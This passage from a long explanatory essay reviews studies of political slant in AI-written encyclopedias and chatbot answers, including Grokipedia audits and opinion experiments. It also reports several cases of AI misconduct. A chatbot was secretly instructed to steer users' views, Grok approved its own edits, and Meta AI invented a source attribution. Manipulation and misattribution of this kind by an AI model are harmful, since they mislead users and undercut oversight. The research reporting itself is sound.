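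Wikipedia's own list naturally favours Wikipedia, and Triedman works part-time as a contractor for a Wikimedia company, although the study was independent of it. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with reliability scores that combine several outside ratings. High-scoring sources made up 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Grokipedia's share was about 22% lower, compared with 39% lower for sources rated generally reliable on Wikipedia's list. Neither set of ratings covers most of the sources the two encyclopedias cite.

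Grokipedia cites at least one source blacklisted by Wikipedia's editors in 5.5% of its articles, about nine times Wikipedia's 0.6%. This overstates the difference because Grokipedia has about twice as many citations, and so twice as many chances to include a blacklisted source. As a share of all citations, blacklisted sources are nearly four times as common in Grokipedia, at between one and two in a thousand.

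Another difference may matter more for history. Nineteen of Grokipedia's hundred most-cited websites are academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's, while Wikipedia relies more on news sites. An encyclopedia that cites more scholarship could give a better account of the Civil War than one that cites newspapers. But we can't tell from a count of websites whether Grok represented the scholarship accurately or chose a fair sample of it.

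### The same story with more praise

Hadad and colleagues used a program to extract who did what to whom from 395 pairs of articles on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. For example, a sentence in which Senator Mark Kelly credits Donald Trump with a peace deal becomes a supportive link from Kelly to Trump. The balance of supportive and hostile links was nearly the same in both encyclopedias for more than three-quarters of the people and organisations the researchers examined. They conclude that Grok mostly kept the structure of Wikipedia's accounts.

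This method would miss some important omissions because it keeps only people, organisations, places and events. Slavery is none of these, so an article could drop it from the causes of secession, as GPT-5-mini's did in LLMpedia, and still have the same network of politicians, states and battles.

The researchers then had a language model classify each sentence in the articles' opening sections, which are often all that people read. Subjects that received more praise on Wikipedia tended to receive more on Grokipedia too, with correlations from 0.47 for US politics to 0.65 for geopolitics. The exceptions included Trump, Marco Rubio and Pete Hegseth, whose Grokipedia articles had more praise and less about controversy than their Wikipedia articles. The paper's introduction describes Grokipedia's language as more conflict-oriented, which doesn't match these results for US politicians.

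### Four models rate 1,394 pairs of articles

Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) conducted the audit with the widest geographical range, *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*. They began with ministers and other cabinet members from 177 countries who served between 2016 and 2023, and found 1,394 with usable articles in both encyclopedias. Political scientists had already scored these politicians' parties on nine subjects, including economics, immigration and LGBT equality. Four language models then rated each article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour).

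On average, the judges rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased in one direction or the other, but some judges were much stricter than others.

| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| Grok-4 | 65.6% | 70.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79.2% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.2% | 89.7% |

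Claude's ratings account for much of the gap. Without them, the shares rated biased would be about 24% and 18%. But all four judges rated Wikipedia neutral more often, including Grok, which might have favoured its own style.

The prompt's definition of neutrality came from Wikipedia's rules, so Vlahos and colleagues removed it and repeated the ratings on 100 pairs. The judges gave the same rating 86% of the time. This suggests that the definition had little effect on the ratings, but models may still have learned from Wikipedia what a neutral article sounds like. Wikipedia supplied about 3% of the weighted training mix for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, according to *Epistemic Substitution* (2025). Vlahos and colleagues did not check the ratings against human readers.

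Article ratings for both encyclopedias varied with politicians' views. In Grokipedia, politicians from economically right-wing parties received more favourable articles, by 0.22 points for each standard deviation to the right. Support for LGBT equality was associated with less favourable articles in Grokipedia (−0.10) and more favourable ones in Wikipedia (+0.08). These results give some support to Musk's complaint that Wikipedia leans towards social liberals, though that lean is smaller than Grokipedia's lean towards the economic right.

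Vlahos and colleagues also report that ideology explains 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% in Wikipedia's. Both figures count the judges' differing standards as well as politicians' views, so ideology alone must explain less.

### Rightward or outward?

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) seems at first to contradict this picture. It compared biographies of Democratic and Republican politicians, 1,162 in February 2026 and 1,614 in November. For each sentence, a classifier estimated the probability that the author supported conservatives and the probability that the author supported liberals. An article's lean is the average of the first probability minus the average of the second, so a higher number is further right.

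In February, 89% of Republicans' biographies were further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, by 0.126 on average. Democrats' biographies showed almost no average shift (0.001), with about half further right and half further left. Averaged over both parties, the shift was about 0.06 to the right, so a study that ignored party would find a modest rightward slant. Across all 98,013 matched biographies, including those of athletes and singers, the shift was only 0.002.

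The researchers then compared the November articles on 1,022 of the politicians with scores based on their votes in Congress, which run from about −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). Lean rose with these scores in both encyclopedias, but about twice as steeply on Grokipedia. The researchers estimate the difference between the two encyclopedias as 0.067 plus 0.227 times the voting score.

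| Voting score | Predicted shift on Grokipedia |
|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.07 to the left |
| −0.3 | almost none |
| 0 | 0.07 to the right |
| +0.3 | 0.14 to the right |
| +0.6 | 0.20 to the right |

The line's constant moves everyone slightly right, and its slope moves the two ends apart. These effects cancel out at about −0.3, well inside the Democrats' range, so the Democratic average did not move even though many individual Democrats did. Both effects move Republicans right. The same line therefore shows both that Grokipedia leans right of Wikipedia and that it pushes both sides outward.

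This is harder to reconcile with the less favourable articles on social liberals that Vlahos and colleagues found. The studies used different samples and asked different questions. A classifier can rate an article as more liberal because it describes a liberal's positions at length, even if it doesn't flatter her. Koch and Posztos acknowledge that their classifier can't separate describing a position from endorsing it. Wikipedia simply reported that Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio had signed a law restricting abortion, while Grokipedia's sentence about the signing began "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier put the probability of a conservative author near zero for Wikipedia's sentence and near one for Grokipedia's. But a critic of DeWine could also have written Grokipedia's words, although "pro-life" is the term his own side prefers.

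The researchers also tested whether Grokipedia favoured politicians whom Musk had supported. Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 shifted by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for Republicans in similarly contested races without his money. The two groups had only 27 and 31 politicians, so the test can rule out a large effect but not a small one.

Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. If it does the same for nineteenth-century figures, its biographies of Robert E. Lee and Frederick Douglass would both be more admiring than Wikipedia's, and neither side of the Civil War would benefit overall. Someone who read only the article on Lee would still get a slanted account. The sample goes back to Andrew Jackson, who became president in 1829, but it is unclear what "supports conservatives"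 means for a politician of his time. The result is more reliable for the 488 scored politicians in the current Congress, where Grokipedia's slope was also about twice Wikipedia's.

Vlahos and colleagues note that nobody has yet compared the two encyclopedias for bias on history. A comparison of their Civil War articles could start by checking which cause each lists first and whether each cites the secession declarations.

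### How far Grokipedia's text travels

Law's *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* uses data from the search-marketing company Ahrefs to count how often AI systems cite each encyclopedia in their answers. Wikipedia had 24.9 million citations, about 70 times as many as Grokipedia's roughly 356,000. But Wikipedia also received about 1,600 times as many visits from search engines, so Grokipedia had about 23 times as many AI citations per search visit. Most of Grokipedia's citations came from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode.

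The marketing firm Profound estimated that Grokipedia accounted for only 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations in early 2026, Storyboard18 reported. According to Stan Ventures, mentions of Grokipedia in the AI summaries above Google's search results fell from about 1,000 a day in January to 132 by 1 April. The same analysis dates the first of those mentions to early October 2025, before Grokipedia existed, so such estimates are rough.

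A small share could still matter on obscure subjects, where a search may return few other pages. It could also grow through a feedback loop. Suppose Grok writes a doubtful sentence about a minor Confederate colonel, ChatGPT repeats it with a citation, and a local history website copies ChatGPT's answer. The next model then finds the claim on two websites and cannot easily trace both to Grok.

Part of such a loop already exists. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia cited people's conversations with Grok 1,050 times. In its biography of Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, the source cited for a sentence about a food contamination scandal was a conversation in which a user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that by early 2026 Grok was also submitting most of the suggested changes to Grokipedia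 and approving them itself.

Editing on Grokipedia then apparently stopped. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages and found no decision on any suggested edit after late April. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the text. By August, about 13,000 suggestions were waiting, including one to mention that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June.

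An article on the events of 1864 goes out of date more slowly than one on SpaceX, but its mistakes last just as long. If Grokipedia listed J. E. B. Stuart, who died in 1864, among the veterans who promoted the Lost Cause, a reader could report the error and nobody would act on it. On Wikipedia, they could usually correct the sentence themselves, and others could see the change and dispute it. This resembles the checking that makes historical consensus trustworthy, although Wikipedia's editors can share blind spots too.

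### Chatbots against foreign propaganda

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports an experiment with NewsGuard in which chatbots did not readily repeat recent propaganda. Such propaganda is a good test of whether slanted pages easily shape chatbots' answers, because false stories can spread before many reliable pages discuss them. The researchers took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, and in July put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access.

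The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. After Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, for example, pro-Russian outlets blamed Ukraine. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

NPR also put the questions to four search engines. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the false story uncritically, while a chatbot failed if it never challenged the story. The standard for search engines was generous, since a user might click only links that repeated the story, but the chatbots still failed less often.

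The AI summaries that appear above search results debunked the stories in most cases, but less often than the chatbots did, and they failed to challenge the stories more often than the ordinary search results did. Most of Google's summaries were right and most of Bing's were wrong, but Bing produced summaries for fewer than half of the questions, so the two companies' results cover different sets of questions. Google objected that the questions were unlike what people normally ask, and that many "failed" answers contained useful context and links.

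Some answers contained a warning, but too late to help much. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It added only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

The experiment is encouraging, but 15 stories are a small sample, and NewsGuard had already investigated all of them. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools make more mistakes when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Similarly, NPR observed that Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones, though a shortage of good pages could explain both the citations and the failures. All the questions were in English, and Waight and colleagues' results suggest that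 asking them in Russian or Chinese might have produced worse answers.

A chatbot with web search should reject the Lost Cause more easily than a month-old rumour, because historians have been publishing rebuttals for decades. But NPR's reviewers compared each answer with a fact check of one central claim, and that kind of test would miss an answer that left out slavery.

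## Whether slanted history changes readers' opinions

Leaving slavery out of an answer does more harm if it changes what readers think. The most direct evidence on whether slanted history changes opinions comes from a preregistered experiment by Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. They had 1,912 Americans read short accounts of two historical events and then asked for their views on related political questions.

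### Four versions of a strike and a protest

The first event was the Third World Liberation Front protests of 1968, in which university students demanded courses on the histories of people of colour. The protests led many universities to set up Ethnic Studies departments. The second was the Seattle General Strike, when 65,000 workers stopped work from 6 to 11 February 1919.

The researchers randomly assigned each reader to one of four kinds of text and used the same kind for both events. One was the Wikipedia article, lightly edited to match the length of the others. The other three came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. For the default version, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they gave it questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, with the answers a liberal or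 a conservative would give. All the summaries were factually accurate.

After each text, readers answered questions such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them across both events.

| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d |
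|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A d of 0.14 means that if we picked one reader of the default summaries and one Wikipedia reader at random, the first would have the more liberal opinion about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For a reader of the liberal version, the figure would be about 58%. A shift of 0.10 points is what we would see if one reader in ten moved a full point on the scale and the other nine didn't move.

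Shu and colleagues describe the default result as a shift from a moderate stance to leaning towards a somewhat liberal one. This wording makes the shift sound larger than it is, because the two averages happen to fall on either side of 3.5, halfway between "moderate" and "somewhat liberal". With about 480 readers per group, the estimate has a margin of error of roughly 0.09 points either way, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice the measured one.

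### Readers of different politics

When Shu and colleagues analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect on any group. This doesn't necessarily contradict the overall result, because if the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error for each would be around 0.15 points, and the experiment would usually miss an effect of 0.10. But the researchers also ran a Bayesian analysis, which compares the evidence for no effect with the evidence for some effect, and found moderate evidence for no effect in each group. Such an analysis can give this result when the real effect is merely smaller than expected. Still, the only evidence that GPT-4o's default slant changes opinions is a modest average effect across all participants, and we can't tell whose opinions changed.

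The liberal version moved all three groups to the left by 0.18 to 0.21 points. The conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives, who moved 0.17 points to the right. Resistance to accounts that conflict with readers' politics doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the liberal version moved conservatives too. Shu and colleagues suggest that the instruction to write as a conservative may have conflicted with GPT-4o's own leanings and produced a less persuasive text.

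### Wikipedia as the baseline

The experiment can't show whether GPT-4o's default summaries moved readers to the left or Wikipedia's articles moved them to the right, because every participant read about the events and the researchers measured opinions only afterwards. The default summaries are 0.05 points to the left of the midpoint between the liberal and conservative versions, which is about 3.52, and Wikipedia is 0.05 points to the right. That midpoint isn't a neutral standard either, but it shows how much a finding of bias depends on the comparison.

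Wikipedia may itself be slanted. Vlahos and colleagues cite research which found that its articles tend to describe public figures on the right somewhat more negatively than those on the left. If its articles on strikes and protests lean the same way, GPT-4o would be more than 0.10 points from a neutral account, but the finding about public figures may not apply to those articles. The researchers also had to choose what to keep when they edited the Wikipedia articles, though they took care to preserve the core information.

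Comparing the liberal and conservative versions avoids the problem, because the same model wrote both. Their readers' opinions differed by 0.31 points, which is good evidence that two accurate accounts of an event can leave people with different political opinions. The comparison doesn't show whether the choice of facts or the wording caused the difference, since the versions could differ in both.

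The default result is harder to generalise. Both events were protests by left-wing movements. In a supplementary analysis, GPT-4o also gave a liberal framing to other events, including anti-union protests and race riots against Black people, but the researchers didn't test how those summaries affected readers. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o, and other models may lean differently or not at all.

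The direction of a slant may also depend on the subject. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that when a neutral article was about gender and diversity, 14% of the AI summaries leaned left and 3% leaned right. On the economy, the summaries shifted slightly to the right, because they moved left-leaning articles towards neutral more often (32%) than right-leaning ones (29%). Summarising an article is a different task from recounting history, but these results are a reason not to assume that a model leans the same way on a labour dispute as on Ethnic Studies.

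### The same summaries taught readers more

In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested what people remember from AI summaries. In their first study, 193 people read about the Seattle strike in either a ChatGPT summary or a text by University of Washington historians, then took a short quiz. The second study used the same two events, four kinds of text and number of participants as the opinion experiment, so the two papers almost certainly describe the same readers.

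In both studies, readers of the default AI summaries scored higher than readers of the human-written Wikipedia text. This effect (d = 0.48) was more than three times as large as the default summaries' effect on opinion. Readers of the liberal and conservative versions also outscored Wikipedia readers, and readers of the conservative version tended to score slightly higher than readers of the other two AI versions. Telling people that AI had written a text made no significant difference. Karell and colleagues can't say for certain why the AI summaries worked better, but the summaries had shorter sentences and scored as easier to read.

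Clearer writing could also explain part of the default summaries' effect on opinion. Readers who understand what the strikers wanted may sympathise with them more, even if the text has no slant. But clarity can't explain all of the experiment's results, because readers of the conservative version learned at least as much and their opinions moved to the right.

The first study's design favoured the AI, since the researchers gave ChatGPT the quiz questions and answers and told it to cover them. The second study avoided this by using only questions that readers could answer from any of the four texts. This made the comparison fair, but it also meant the quiz couldn't detect omissions. For example, someone who read a summary that left out the strikers' demands could still get full marks if every question was about dates and numbers. A slanted text can therefore raise a reader's quiz score while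 shifting their politics, and a teacher couldn't detect the shift from the score alone.

### Events that people already have views on

Dolan (2026) reports in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* that Karell had half expected to find no effect on opinion. Karell thinks the experiment found one because few people know much about either event. He would have expected no effect for the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, since many people already hold strong views about them.

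*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) partly supports this idea. The experiment showed 2,004 people mock search results on debated health issues, with an AI summary stressing benefits, one stressing harms, or no summary. The summaries moved attitudes towards their own position (d = 0.25 to 0.27), about as much as the liberal version of the historical summaries did. Summaries stressing benefits had more influence on people who knew less about the issue, but familiarity made no significant difference to attitudes when the summary stressed harms.

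Most Americans say they know something about the American Civil War, according to YouGov's *What do Americans think about Civil War*, and many have an opinion on its cause. In this respect, the war is closer to the Capitol riot than to the Seattle strike. One summary that left out slavery would probably not change many of those opinions. But few people have a settled view of the drownings at Ebenezer Creek, so a slanted account of them could have more influence. Nobody has run the experiment with Civil War texts, although the two summaries of Sherman's march would be easy to test.

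### Whether small effects add up

In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Karell says that the effects are modest but "could compound" for someone who often asks chatbots for facts. If each summary moved an opinion by 0.10 points and nothing faded, ten summaries would move it one point, for example from moderate to somewhat liberal. The experiment measured opinions immediately after reading, so it can't show whether the shift lasts. Karell told Dolan that further research would be needed to find out whether the effects accumulate.

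The best evidence so far suggests that the effects of small, repeated attempts at persuasion don't add up so easily. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four ordinary weeks, they secretly told one group's chatbot to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. They limited these arguments to a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. Everyone else used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

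Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. The researchers estimated that in a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The margin of error for the covert campaign runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so its effect could easily be zero.

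Lack of exposure explains part of this. The chatbot never mentioned basic income to four in ten people in the covert group, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But when the researchers adjusted for exposure, the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was still only 0.068. They also used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings. The top third went on to have 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but were no more persuaded. Weekly surveys also showed no clear sign that the effect grew as conversations accumulated.

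Part of the effect may have faded within days. The effect was 0.099 among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, compared with 0.059 among those with an opening in the previous week. Velez and colleagues warn that these groups weren't formed at random, so the difference could have other causes. In an earlier test on the same platform, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that praised it. Those conversations moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and about three-fifths of the shift remained three weeks later. A deliberate conversation may therefore have a more lasting effect than a passing remark.

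Someone who asks a chatbot about the Seattle strike is closer to the second case. They get a whole answer on the subject they asked about, whereas the covert chatbot's remarks on basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, so the field experiment probably understates the effect of one slanted history answer. On the other hand, all of the chatbot's arguments concerned a single policy. A model's default slant would be spread over strikes, wars and famines, so ten slanted answers might move ten different opinions slightly rather than one opinion a lot. These small shifts could still add up if they all pushed readers towards the same general outlook, which neither experiment measured.

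Some evidence suggests that repetition matters. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves across several kinds of judgement. None of this evidence concerns historical accounts.

School textbooks are a closer comparison. China introduced a new curriculum province by province between 2004 and 2010, so Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and ideology*, could compare students who had studied it with students who had not. They found that it often changed political attitudes in the way the government wanted, but the evidence on behaviour was mixed. According to VoxEU's *Curriculum and ideology*, students taught the new curriculum were more likely to see China's political system as democratic, trust officials and be sceptical of an unconstrained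 market. The survey covered students at elite universities, who had presumably studied the textbooks carefully, and some answered it years after leaving school.

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that it will be hard to use AI to change public opinion durably on a large scale, partly because most people consume little political news. This is a good reason to doubt that chatbots will transform the views of adults who seldom ask about politics. It applies less to pupils, who have to study history even if it doesn't interest them. A pupil who used the same chatbot for every history assignment would be in a situation more like that of the Chinese students than that of the voters in the field experiment, but no study has yet followed such pupils.

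## What a neutral answer would be

If accurate accounts can still move readers' opinions, developers need some idea of what a fair account would contain. Most people would call such an account neutral, but they mean different things by the word. Some want a model to report what specialists have concluded. Others want it to set out each side's case, to write something that supporters of every party accept as fair, or to show its sources and mark where interpretation begins.

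### Four answers to one question

These standards lead to different answers to "What caused the American Civil War?" A model that followed specialist consensus might write:

> Slavery caused secession. The first seven states left because they thought Lincoln's election endangered slavery, as several of their conventions wrote at the time. War followed because Lincoln refused to accept that they could leave. Disputes over tariffs mattered much less. Historians still disagree about whether better politicians could have kept the peace.

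A model that gave each side its case might write:

> Many Americans believe that the South seceded to protect slavery. They point to the secession declarations and to the Confederate constitution, which guaranteed the right to own slaves. Many others believe that it seceded to defend states' rights. They point out that most Confederate soldiers owned no slaves, and that Lincoln said he was fighting to save the Union.

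A model that wanted readers of all parties to find its answer fair might write:

> The North and South had argued for decades about slavery and how much power the states should have. When Lincoln won in 1860, Southern leaders feared for slavery and for their influence in Washington, and claimed a right to leave the Union. Lincoln believed no state had that right. Soldiers on both sides fought bravely, and more than 600,000 of them died.

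And a model that showed its sources might write:

> Mississippi's delegates wrote in 1861 that their position was "thoroughly identified with the institution of slavery". South Carolina's delegates claimed a right to secede and complained that northern states would not return people who had escaped from slavery. Alexander Stephens, the Confederate vice president, called slavery the immediate cause of secession in March 1861, but said after the war that the real conflict was over theories of government. Most historians trust the earlier statements more and interpret them as showing that the first seven states seceded to protect slavery.

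The consensus answer begins with its conclusion, the sourced answer ends with it, and the other two never quite reach one. Only the two-sided answer mentions soldiers who owned no slaves. It uses them as evidence against slavery as a cause, but omits that many of them lived in slaveholding households. The answer for all parties leaves out the secession declarations, which are the best evidence available but would present the war as one side's decision rather than a shared quarrel. It instead discusses the soldiers' courage, which few readers would dispute but which has nothing to do with the war's cause.

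### Arguments for and against each standard

The case for relying on specialist consensus is that historians have already checked the evidence. Few people who ask about the war can compare Stephens's two explanations with the Confederate constitution, but historians have done so and have corrected one another's mistakes.

A consensus of specialists can be wrong. A model that followed the consensus in 1935 would probably have repeated U. B. Phillips's portrayal of slavery as mild. The standard is still defensible, because historians eventually corrected themselves and a model that overruled them would probably be wrong more often than right. But the risk of error gives a model reason to report how firm a consensus is as well as what it is. Historians also agree more about conclusions than about which facts to include. They agree on why South Carolina seceded, but they have no agreed list of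 facts for a short answer about Sherman's march.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, makes a good argument for presenting each side's case. It describes forming opinions as "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity", which a model should support without steering the user. Presenting both sides also limits the damage when a developer favors the wrong one.

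The main objection to presenting both sides is false balance. A related problem is that someone has to decide who the sides are. For the American Civil War, they could be two groups of present-day Americans, who disagree about whether the cause was slavery or states' rights, or two groups of historians, who disagree about whether anyone could have avoided the war. They could also be the two governments of 1861. A fair account of the Confederate position would then have to include its leaders' own words from that year, which were largely a defence of slavery. None of these pairs includes the people enslaved in the Confederate states.

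Asking whether readers of every party find an answer fair is practical, because the company doesn't have to decide what is true and because an accurate answer does little good if half its readers dismiss it as propaganda. But this standard changes with public opinion. An answer that named only slavery as the cause of the Civil War would probably have seemed slanted to more Americans in 2011, when states' rights was the more popular explanation in Pew's poll, than in 2023, though the evidence about 1860 had hardly changed. In South Carolina, where about half of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "both equally", an answer that falsely gave the two causes equal weight might score best. Readers also can't object to an omission they don't know about.

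Showing the sources lets readers catch mistakes, as the historian did when he or she looked up the industrialist's letter and found the missing "not". But the model still selects which sources to show. It could quote Stephens's postwar book accurately and still mislead readers by leaving out his speech in Savannah.

Marking where interpretation begins can also mislead readers. A claim about why people acted is an interpretation, so "the first seven states seceded to protect slavery" gets that label, while the text of Stephens's speech counts as a source. Yet there is more doubt about his exact words, which survive only in a reporter's sketch, than about the reason for secession. A reader who takes "interpretation" to mean "opinion" will doubt the better-supported claim. A model could reduce this problem by giving the strength of the evidence for each interpretation.

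### Where the standards agree

All four standards require an answer to include slavery. It is the explanation for the war that specialists accept, that one of the two sides in the public argument gives, and that most Democrats and most Republicans chose in YouGov's 2023 poll. It is also the main subject of the declarations. The two LLMpedia articles in which GPT-5-mini omitted slavery from the war's causes therefore fail all four standards.

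Much of the remaining disagreement disappears if the answer separates secession from the war. A model could write that the first seven states seceded to protect slavery and claimed a constitutional right to do so, that Lincoln went to war to restore the Union, and that historians still dispute whether anyone could have prevented the fighting. This answer gives the consensus, includes the reasons each government gave at the time, and rests on documents a model can cite. It would not satisfy someone who wants the Lost Cause presented as an equal alternative. Finding out whether both parties' supporters consider it fair would require a survey of readers.

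### Tests that assume a standard

Researchers who measure political slant usually have to assume one of these standards. Sean Westwood (Dartmouth), Justin Grimmer (Stanford) and Andrew Hall (Stanford) relied on readers' judgement. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 people in the United States rate the slant of the answers.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that readers perceived nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Democrats and Republicans agreed on this, though Republicans perceived a stronger slant. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which had the weakest. xAI's models had the second strongest, despite the company's promise of unbiased answers.

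Harrison reports that readers' average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral, but that Republicans perceived a slant in all eight companies' models and Democrats in seven. A possible explanation for this apparent conflict is that the averages include people who support neither party.

The researchers also prompted models to take a neutral stance. Readers found these answers less biased and of higher quality, trusted them more, and said they would be more likely to use the model. On the death penalty, for example, a model from Alibaba had argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and readers rated its answer as left-leaning. A neutral answer from one of Google's models gave strong arguments for both positions and concluded that there was no widespread consensus. Neutral answers were also more likely to contain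 words such as "complex", "balance" and "sides".

On the death penalty, readers preferred an answer that presented each side's case. The same instruction could do harm on the cause of secession, because a model might describe a question that specialists have settled as complex and two-sided. Hall told Harrison that what users think is neutral may be factually wrong, and that some matters of fact or principle may need to outweigh perceptions of slant. He and his colleagues plan to test questions where the facts are clear, and he thinks readers might see even a plain statement of facts as biased.

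Hall also raises the possibility of companies offering separate models for different political views, so that no company dictates values to everyone. For history, this would resemble LLMpedia's three editors. Readers could choose their own emphasis, but those who most need a fact might be the least likely to choose a model that includes it.

The Washington Post's June 2026 test used a different standard. Its reporters asked six leading chatbots political questions and sorted the answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results.

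| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Gemini and Claude gave both sides in their other answers. GPT-5.5 gave only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. The percentages are all consistent with a set of 30 questions. If there were 30, Claude and Grok differed by one answer.

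This scoring method treats presenting both sides as neutral. When the reporters asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, saying that expansion could strengthen the economy. Depending on the standard, that makes Gemini either more neutral or just more willing to argue for conquest. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so asking for both sides in those cases would treat facts or basic rights as negotiable.

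In both tests, OpenAI's models were the most slanted and Google's the least, although the tests took place about a year apart and used different models. The results differ for DeepSeek, which readers in the earlier study rated close to neutral on average. DeepSeek's models may have changed, or readers may notice a missing argument less reliably than someone who is looking for one.

Anthropic's test of even-handedness instead measures how evenly a model treats paired prompts, one showing a preference for a left-leaning view and the other for a right-leaning one. *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"* reports scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

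A model can help a liberal and a conservative equally well and still favour one side when the user has expressed no view. Anthropic's test mostly concerns prompted bias, while the Post's concerns latent bias. The high scores on Anthropic's test are therefore compatible with the Post's finding that newer versions of Claude and Grok gave only left-leaning arguments on about two-fifths of its questions. Anthropic acknowledged that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

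Some researchers combine several standards in one score. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Forum AI found that answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so most of the failures must have involved something else. The combined figure doesn't show whether the other failures came from slanted answers or poor sources, and those problems would need different remedies.

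### Why policy results may not carry over to history

These results come mostly from questions about what a government should do. People who agree on every fact about the death penalty can still disagree about whether to keep it, so an answer that supports only one side usually relies on a value judgment. But evidence can support or contradict an answer to "Why did South Carolina secede?", so an answer that gives only one explanation may be correct.

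Historical explanations also don't divide neatly by party. Most Republicans name slavery as a cause of the Civil War too, so a scorer who labelled that answer left-leaning would misdescribe most of the right. The historians Charles and Mary Beard played down slavery but had no sympathy for the Lost Cause.

The few Civil War articles available don't match the policy results either. In LLMpedia, only the article by GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, left out slavery, whereas we would expect OpenAI's models to be especially quick to name it if a left-leaning slant on policy carried over to history. Two articles are weak evidence, and the Post tested a different OpenAI model, but the mismatch is a reason to test history separately. Such a test would also need to look for missing facts, because slant on policy often appears as a recommendation, while an account of a war can leave out why it began without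 recommending anything.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

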